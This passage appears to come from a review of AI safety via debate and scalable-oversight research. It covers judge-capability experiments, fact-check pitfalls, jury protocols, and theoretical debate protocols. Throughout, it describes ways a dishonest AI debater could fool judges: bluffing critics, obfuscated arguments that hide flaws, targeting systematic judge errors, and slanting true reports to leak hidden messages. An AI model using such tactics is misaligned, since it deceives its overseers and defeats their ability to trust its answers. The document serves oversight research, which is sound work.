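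Engels and colleagues also estimated the success of a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. If the last system is 400 points above the first overseer, the best chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, less than two percentage points better than a coin flip. In their other games (the party game Mafia, hiding backdoors in code, and a simulated escape by an AI), it succeeds 9% to 14% of the time. Debate's success rate is much higher mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Adding steps also has a drawback, because every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 72% of the time both work only 52% of the time.

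### How capable the judge has to be

A small 2026 experiment isolated the effect of the judge's ability by keeping the debaters the same. A researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 describe three fictional continents and write 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, read the descriptions and debated each question three times. One judge was another copy of that model and the other was the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and neither could see the descriptions. The larger judge sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of debates and the smaller one in 18.6%.

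The debaters were equally strong, so under the formula, the odds on the true answer are $t^r$, which is about 52 to 1 for the larger judge and 4.4 to 1 for the smaller. The larger judge may be better at recognising falsehoods, which would mean a higher truth advantage $t$, or it may just be sharper, with an $r$ about 2.7 times as high. Only a higher $t$ would reliably help against a stronger liar, but debates between equals can't distinguish the two explanations.

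The capability gap between debaters and judge poorly predicts whether debate will help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the researchers ran a consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

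The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. The last column of the table below shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

| Debaters and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
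|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% | 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

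Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. The debater solves about 9 percentage points more problems than the judge in both the first and fourth rows, yet debate helped only in the first. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the last two rows, the critic had essentially no such advantage.

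This is a second reason a weak honest debater may not help. When the judge can see everything, a critic who is no better than the judge at spotting errors adds nothing, even if its opponent is equally weak.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the pattern. The result also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Simpler instructions improved the judge's performance without a critic, which reduced the gain in the first row to 7.3 points.

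### Checking a claim or taking someone's word for it

In the last two rows, judges checked the work less once a critic was involved, and treated the critic's view as testimony to summarise. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one debate of each kind.

In the successful example, the task was to build a tree of $n$ points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, reached by attaching every other point directly to the root. The proposer's program only ruled out totals below $n$. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case with three points and a total of 3, where the minimum is 5. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the failing case through the code and rejected the program.

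In the unsuccessful example, the proposer's program failed only when the input was zero, and the critic correctly said so. The judge made a table of checks, but in the row for zero it assumed a special case that wasn't in the program. The judge then dismissed the critic's objection with high confidence.

When debate helped, it mainly reduced approvals of wrong solutions, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while rejections of correct solutions hardly changed. Later rebuttals made almost no difference, since judges who read only the critic's first message reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The critics in this experiment chose which side to take and were not trained to win. Google DeepMind's weakened judge did benefit from a rebuttal, but it faced a critic that had learned to bluff.

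In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. Judges who follow an honest critic this closely do well, but they would do very badly with a dishonest one unless their checks caught the lies. Elasky and colleagues didn't test what happens with a dishonest critic.

Making the two sides cooperate is another way to give a weak judge something small enough to check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a protocol in which two AI consultants try to settle their disagreement or narrow it to one precise point, which the judge then verifies. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that this works better than competitive debate when the judge is weak. However, a dishonest debater has little reason to help find the point that would expose its false answer.

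### When a few fact-checks make things worse

Judges in the fictional-worlds experiment could also check facts. After reading a debate, the judge could query another copy of the 70B model about whether the description supported a particular claim, which returned "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest side won.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
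|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

The larger judge made about five times as many mistakes with two checks as with none. It made no mistakes with 20 checks, but that result comes from only 39 debates.

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from wrong answers by the fact-checker. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The description included the payment but no mention of a dispute, and the fact-checker answered "no". The honest side was right about the payment, but the answer made it look unreliable.

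The smaller judge made a different mistake in about 80% of its cases. It chose a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, learned that the claim was true, and concluded that the dishonest debater was right about the question.

In both cases, judges gave a single check too much weight. Suppose the fact-checker contradicts 30% of a dishonest debater's claims and, by mistake, 10% of an honest one's. A judge who is 95% sure that a debater is honest should still be 86% sure after one of that debater's claims fails. A claim that passes is even weaker evidence, since 70% of a dishonest debater's claims also pass. A stronger dishonest debater could exploit this overweighting by filling its case with true but irrelevant claims.

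A better fact-checker would fix the first problem. The second depends on whether the judge can tell which claims determine the answer, and the larger judge was better at that.

### What the judge believed beforehand

In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges chose between two statements about science or technology, on topics such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

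The improvement after debate, from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92, was statistically significant. But the final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clear that these judges did better than chance. Their confidence was still informative. When this group is combined with people who later discussed the debates, judges reported at least 85% confidence in 28% of verdicts, and three-quarters of those verdicts were right. A developer could act on those and use another method for the rest.

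Model judges started out knowing much more, and most gained little.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and helps less when the judge already knows the answer or has to give up a belief. They also suspect that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, though the human judges were probably the weakest and still benefited.

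To test the effect of beliefs directly, the researchers instructed some model judges to hold a true or a false general view of the topic, such as the view that nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate reinforced the assigned view. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among judges with the true view and fell from 13% to 8% among those with the false one. With the false view, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The judges were also told to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so some may have been following the instruction to hold a view over the instruction to change it.

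When a judge starts with a false belief, the dishonest debater has an advantage. Reading both sides didn't reliably overcome that advantage, even though the honest debater was as strong as its opponent.

### Style that helps either side

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, come closer to testing unequal debaters with human judges. They generated debates about detective puzzles in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias. The rewrites either added an extra supporting reason and more words, used impressive jargon, relied on logical fallacies, or planted an early impression and kept returning to it. Half of the rewrites helped the honest side and half the dishonest one.

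Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit. On average, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The experiment was too small to show that any one of the four techniques worked by itself. The effect may be larger than that of a typical rewrite, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges.

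Either side could use the rewriting, so its effect resembles a difference in $k$. A shift from 50% to 58.6% equals about 60 rating points. If only the dishonest side used these techniques, the honest side would need a truth advantage of more than 60 points to win most debates. The advantage was far larger than that with human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, where quotations were verified, but probably smaller with Carro and colleagues' judges, who had nothing verified. These were also fixed rewrites by a model following instructions, whereas a debater trained against human judges could learn which techniques work best on them.

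### Judges that learn from the debates

In most experiments, the judge stays the same however hard the debaters try to persuade it. A 2026 version of the original pixel game shows how much this matters. Each image is divided into 36 squares, and the judge, a weak classifier, sees only four. In consultancy, an agent names what the image shows and picks all four squares. In debate, an adversary picks two of the four to make the judge doubt the agent's answer. The main measure is how often the agent's answer is right, because a developer would use that answer.

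The researchers could also vary how strongly the agents optimised their choices. An agent could choose squares at random, choose at random from its best few options (a method called quantilisation), or search for the best possible choice.

With a judge trained only on random squares and then frozen, the consultant's accuracy fell as it became more capable. On six versions of the image data, accuracy was between 3 and 23 percentage points lower with a full search than with random choices, because a full search finds the rare combinations of squares that fool the classifier, such as four that make a 3 look like an 8. In debate, accuracy stayed within about 4 points of its starting level because the adversary could spoil such combinations. But debate beat averaging the judge's opinion over random squares by less than 3 points at most.

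In some runs, the two agents were unequal in strength. A stronger adversary made the other agent's answers slightly more accurate in nearly every version, but it made the judge's own reading of the image less accurate, because half the squares were there to create doubt. Google DeepMind's lying critic similarly made the verdicts worse while the solver kept improving.

Next, the researchers kept retraining the judge on the squares that the agents were choosing. The consultant could no longer fool it as easily, and debate lost its advantage. On handwritten digits, with a judge who could also see the agent's answer, consultancy reached 94.4% accuracy. Two-turn debates reached 93.3% to 94.1%, and longer ones did worse. Part of debate's benefit with a fixed judge may therefore come from keeping persuaders away from the judge's blind spots, which retraining can also do.

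Retraining the judge can also fail. One version trained the judge only to say whether the agent's answer was right. The judge's training error fell steadily, but most agents ended up naming the right digit about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. A judge can probably get a low error on that task by rejecting nearly everything, which leaves the agent no incentive to answer correctly. Retraining also requires the correct answers, which developers lack for the questions where they most need a judge, and they can't retrain human judges this way.

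The game is also very simple. Its agents choose evidence but never explain it, so the game can't show what a judge would gain from arguments.

### More than one judge

Random errors tend to cancel over many debates, but a dishonest debater can target a systematic error. According to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, both the safety case for debate by Buhl and colleagues and a research agenda from Anthropic identify systematic human error as a weak point. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. As Carro and colleagues summarize the argument, dishonest debaters could win by exploiting such errors, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk because its members have different weaknesses.

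A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose each trick fools 30% of judges, and the dishonest side can try several tricks in training and keep one that works. The table gives the dishonest side's chance of finding a trick that fools most of the jury.

| Jury | 1 trick | 10 tricks | 100 tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, or any number of copies | 30% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 7 judges with independent weaknesses | 13% | 74% | Nearly 100% |
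| 31 judges with independent weaknesses | 1% | 9% | 62% |

Adding copies of the same judge gives no protection against a liar, because a trick that fools one copy fools all of them. Using different judges helps a lot, but a stronger liar can try more tricks, so the jury has to grow as the debaters get stronger.

Real judges' errors are also far from independent. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models at judging whether answers were correct, found that the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. Its formula for the variance of a panel's errors implies that $K$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ are worth

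$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, seven judges are worth 1.75, and no panel of any size is worth more than 2.

Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and juries of models. Among people, voting weighted by confidence improved accuracy the most, from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and majority voting gave the second-largest improvement. Letting jurors discuss the debate made no further difference. Increasing the number of model judges from three to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy under any method.

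Discussion made panels of identical models conform. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus. In panels of seven copies that were allowed to disagree, minority judges who had been told the true view gave up a correct answer 17% of the time, while those told the false view gave up a wrong answer 9% of the time. In panels that mixed five different models, the pattern reversed. Minority judges gave up a correct answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time, and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so it's unclear which kind of diversity helped.

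None of the debaters tried to find weaknesses in these juries. They argued for statements that the researchers had written in advance, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore describe average cases. Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case crucial, where a dishonest debater can search for and choose the false claims most likely to fool the jury.

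## Protocols in which honesty beats an opponent with unlimited computation

A handicap has to match the gap between the debaters, and a jury has to grow as the dishonest side learns more tricks. Computer scientists have looked for rules that avoid both requirements by making extra strength useless to the dishonest side. Such rules exist in theory, and each works against an opponent of any strength, provided the honest side can perform a particular task.

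### Checking a single step

Suppose Alice, an AI system, adds up 1,024 receipts, and another system, Bob, tries to prove the total wrong. The judge has time for one addition. Alice writes down the running total after every receipt, and Bob may name one line that doesn't follow from the line before it. The judge checks only that line. If the running total goes from 48,210 to 48,425 after a receipt for 35, Bob names that line, the judge finds that the total should be 48,245, and Alice loses.

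However capable Alice is, a wrong final total must come from at least one wrong line. If every line is right, Bob has nothing to name, however capable Bob is. The honest side therefore wins every time, as long as it can do the sum itself. If doing the sum takes effort $C$, then

$$p = 1 \quad \text{whenever} \quad e_H \ge C,$$

and neither the dishonest side's effort nor its capability appears. Under the ratio formula with $t = 2$ and $r = 1$, an opponent 1,000 times as capable would leave the honest side a 0.2% chance of winning. Here the same opponent gains nothing by trying. But the protection ends abruptly below $C$. If Bob can't do the sum and names a line at random, it catches a single false line one time in 1,024.

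In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little the judge must read in a game like this. Alice's computation is a circuit of gates that each combine two bits into one. The judge reads the address of the gate that Bob disputes, the output Alice claimed for it, and its two inputs. For a circuit with $s$ gates, this takes $\log_2 s + 3$ bits. With about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 of which are the address, and doubling the number of gates adds one more bit.

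The same method applies to the judge's reasoning about a debate. Alice can write out that reasoning, and Bob can name one wrong step in it. The paper uses this to prove that, for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

No protocol can do much better. If a judge reads 20 bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, those choices can lead to only about a million different bits, so the judge needs to read about 20 when the answer depends on a million input bits. The paper gives that figure for a million-bit input, but it is a minimum. If checking the debate takes a circuit of a trillion gates, the formula gives 43. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation, so Bob always finds the false step.

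### When neither side can find the flaw

In the receipts example, both sides follow the same procedure. In an open-ended debate, Alice chooses how to break a claim into smaller ones, so she can make an obfuscated argument by choosing a breakdown that hides the error.

In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example with prime numbers. Suppose that $N$ is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that $N$ is prime. Both debaters can quickly show that $N$ has factors, but no efficient way to find them is publicly known. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root of $N$ into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. If Bob guesses, Alice splits the range he chose into ten again. After ten rounds of guessing, Bob has one chance in ten billion of having picked the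 range with the factor every time.

Alice can do this without being stronger than Bob or knowing where the flaw is. In contest terms, she has raised $C$, the effort that honesty requires, beyond what Bob can manage, with almost no effort of her own.

The judge can't reject an argument just because the opponent says it has a hidden flaw, since a dishonest opponent could say the same of a sound argument. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will find it only 2% of the time, so the false argument will usually look sound.

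*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* credits Beth Barnes with pointing out the problem in 2020. It also arises outside cryptography. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation emerged naturally in earlier experiments, and think that debaters may tend to use it in some settings. Irving has commented that later experiments on scalable oversight were too underpowered to detect it, in which case its absence from their results is only weak evidence against it.

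### Writing out the whole argument

One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to require Alice to write out its full argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Alice could not then use the prime-number trick, because it would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

In the 2018 theory, the honest side might have to carry out exponentially many steps. Here its work grows in proportion to $T \log T$ for a computation of $T$ steps, which is little more than solving the problem takes. The honest strategy wins whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent has unlimited computation.

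The protocol treats human judgment as a black box that anyone can query. The debaters predict what a person would say about each step, and a real person rules only on the step in dispute. Suppose Alice drafts a long contract and writes out the reasoning behind every clause. Bob disputes one point, and a person reads a few sentences to rule on it. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the contract is.

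The number of human opinions needed can be fixed and still be large. Because human judgment is noisy, one version of the protocol has the judge settle a disputed step by collecting repeated, independent opinions on it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* restates this version with its constants, which imply about 20 million opinions on one step even for the least sensitive computations the paper considers. Proofs often use generous constants, so the real requirement may be far lower.

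The bigger limitation is that the protocol excludes anything Alice can't write out in full. A programming system would have to document its code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A system whose knowledge comes from experience rather than a chain of reasoning couldn't use the protocol at all.

### Betting on where the error is

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short, branching form of argument and makes the prover, Alice, responsible for locating an error. Bob, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a sensible probability.

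Take the ten ranges again. Bob knows that one of them contains the factor but has no idea which, so it gives each range a 10% chance. Alice can pick a range and say that 10% is too high. Nine times out of ten Alice is right and gains 0.1, the size of Bob's error. One time in ten the factor is there, and Alice loses 0.9. The average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

An Alice that could factor $N$ would do much better, because it could point to the right range, say that 10% is too low, and gain 0.9 every time. The honest estimator therefore has to match the prover's abilities. How much computation it needs depends heavily on $q$, the number of smaller claims at each level, because the bound includes a factor of $q\,2^{3q}$. That factor is about 1,500 with three claims and over 10 billion with ten. The computation it needs can therefore fairly be called "comparable" to the opponent's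 only when Alice splits each claim into a few pieces.

The guarantee is stronger when the prover is honest and the estimator, Bob, is dishonest. The prover then wins against an estimator of any size, because the stakes rise each round. If Bob starts with a false probability, it must either stick to the falsehood until a human judgment exposes it or return to the truth and contradict its earlier figure. Either way, Bob loses more than it had gained by then.

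This works only for stable arguments. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a small chance $\varepsilon$ of changing between true and false. An argument is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three of its authors corrected the error.

The equilibrium is also weaker. It is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Alice commits first, so Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does. The guarantee covers Alice's average accuracy over many questions, so it allows some false answers.

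The theorem's conditions are demanding. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels of argument, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires Alice to have a stable argument with answerable claims on all but about 2.4 questions in a million. Training must also bring each side's reward within about 0.0000024 of the best that side could get, on a scale from −1 to 1. Accuracy might still be good under looser conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

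### Picking a claim at random

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, applies to the same stable arguments but gives Bob an easier job. Suppose Alice claims that a majority of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so Alice has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least about a 26% chance of finding a false report.

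If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support the assumption, one false report is enough to overturn the conclusion, and a random pick finds it only 2% of the time. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive to a single false report, and Alice loses. The same objection defeats the prime-number trick, because its conclusion depends on all ten claims being true.

For more complicated arguments, Bob solves a standard optimisation problem that says how often to pick each claim. The measure of sensitivity that comes out of it is equivalent to $\rho$. At every level, Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of staying on a false branch, so over $d$ levels it catches a lie with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, whatever Alice does. If Bob repeats the debate $m$ times, its chance of catching the lie at least once is no less than

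$$1 - (1 - \rho^{-d})^m.$$

The honest side's effort appears here as $m$, but the dishonest side's effort doesn't appear. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, one debate catches a liar about 0.1% of the time, 1,000 debates 62% of the time, and about 3,070 debates 95% of the time. By comparison, if Alice split every claim into 99 parts, checking everything would take 9.5 billion judgments.

Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both sides, so neither can do better by lying, whatever the other does. This holds for every question that has a suitable argument, not just on average.

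The table compares what each protocol asks of the honest side.

| Protocol | Dishonest side's computation | What the honest side must be able to do | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original theory (2018) | Unlimited | Find any flaw, even if it takes exponentially many steps | Honest side wins every debate |
| Doubly-efficient (2023) | Unlimited | Produce or check the full argument | Honest strategy wins against any opponent |
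| Prover-estimator (2025) | Unlimited for an estimator, but not for a prover | Prover: answer every claim in a stable argument. Estimator: give realistic probabilities, using somewhat more computation than the prover | Stackelberg equilibrium, accurate on average |
| Random picking (October 2026) | Unlimited | Prover: answer every claim in a stable argument. Critic: measure sensitivity and pick claims | Dominant strategy on each question, with repeated debates |

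The last row suggests that a weaker honest system should play Bob, who only has to understand how the parts of the argument fit together, whereas Alice must know the answer to every claim she makes. Irving insists on this requirement for Alice because without it, one could rewrite a problem algebraically so that plenty of independent evidence always existed, and the argument would count as stable even though nobody could answer the claims in it. A weak but trusted critic can therefore check a much stronger proposer, as long as there is enough computation for the repetitions.

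That requirement looks unavoidable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that any protocol needs a number of human judgments proportional to $\rho^d$ if it can only ask people questions and has no access to how they reach their answers. This holds even if the judge has an honest helper and can see the whole argument. The 23 bits in the circuit game depended on a critic who knew where the false step was, and the judge may need thousands of rulings when nobody knows.

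Many true arguments are also too sensitive, such as mathematical proofs, which usually fail if any one step does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters give machine-checked proofs of mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on accumulated evidence.

### A judge with predictable errors

All these theorems define truth by human judgment. If people reliably get some kind of question wrong, the honest strategy in these theorems is to give the wrong answer that people would endorse.

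Suppose instead that the right answer means the true answer. A dishonest debater can then steer the argument towards a step that the judge gets wrong. If the judge wrongly rejects one in 10,000 correct steps, a computation with a million correct steps contains about 100 that a dishonest Bob could successfully challenge. Bob needs only one, but he has to search for it, so extra computation helps the dishonest side again.

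Random errors do less harm because the judge can look at the same step several times. But they matter when a debate is run thousands of times and a single loss is taken as proof of lying. If the judge wrongly rejects an honest claim once in 1,000 debates, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 3,070 debates, the same chance a liar would have with a perfect judge.

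### True reports with a slant

A debater may also want something besides the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a hypothetical debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The winning debater proves that it is, but picks evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to believe that maintenance was neglected, a claim nobody examined.

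The paper models this with the noisy-judge version of doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice reports a probability for each step of a computation. She slants her reports by shifting every one slightly up or slightly down, depending on the hidden message. If the shift is small enough, an honest Bob has no grounds to object, and Alice wins about as often as before. But the leaked information grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift, until the judge's record of the debate reveals much of the message.

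With the constants for the least sensitive computations, the shift the paper proves safe for Alice is only about 0.04 percentage points per report, so this channel matters mainly in very long debates. A debater would have far more room in ordinary language, where many arguments can support the same true conclusion.

As a remedy, the paper lets Bob complain about a consistent slant across a run of recent reports, even when no single report is bad enough to challenge. An unslanted Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose slant is large enough for the check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. A longer run lets the check detect smaller slants but gives the judge more work. By the paper's formulas, the run must cover more than 256 reports before the check is sure to catch any of the previously safe shifts.

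Even with that check, the guarantee covers only one type of bias. Extra strength can still help a debater choose among many winning arguments, even if it no longer helps the debater win.

### Whether training finds the honest strategy

A theorem about the best strategy does not establish how quickly a model would learn it. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, a lying Alice may lose only one debate in 1,024. If developers trained on batches of eight attempts with one debate each, 99% of the batches would contain no loss to learn from. Developers would have to repeat each debate many times before assigning a reward.

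For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always faces something close to the best reply. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that a dominant strategy is easier to train because the right way to play doesn't depend on the opponent. But once Alice stops lying, Bob no longer gains anything by checking carefully, and training may let that skill fade until Alice can benefit from lying again. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires guarantees that training explores enough strategies to find the better ones.

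In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that unlimited computation is the right thing to worry about. They expect AI systems to surpass people mainly by having learned more about the world. In their model, the debaters don't know at first which arguments will convince the judge and have to learn this from the judge's verdicts, one at a time.

In one of their examples, a single question has two possible answers, and Alice can use either of two arguments. If she uses the good argument, the judge picks the true answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the bad one, the judge repeats Bob's answer. Alice starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only after losing. If Bob always contradicts Alice, she loses 1.5 times on average before settling on the true answer. If Bob always agrees, there is a one in four chance that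 Alice starts with the false answer and the bad argument, wins, and keeps giving the false answer forever.

If Bob cares only about its worst case, every strategy is equally good, because an Alice with the true answer and the good argument always wins. That includes agreeing, which looks like a foolish strategy. Lechner and colleagues therefore compare Bob's losses with the fewest it could have had, and by that measure contradicting is the better strategy in this example.

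That doesn't solve the problem in general. In another of their examples, opposed debaters with the improved objective can still give the wrong answer half the time, while two debaters who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers explore training debaters to cooperate. Like other cooperative protocols, this would be of little use against a system whose goal is to make the false answer win.

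They also find that training magnifies the judge's errors, even when both debaters cooperate. In standard models of learning from examples, a learner's error rate eventually falls to about the rate of errors in the feedback. In debate, however, each wrong verdict on some problems can cause a number of mistakes proportional to $d$, the number that learning would take with a perfect judge, so wrong verdicts do more damage when the problem is harder to learn.
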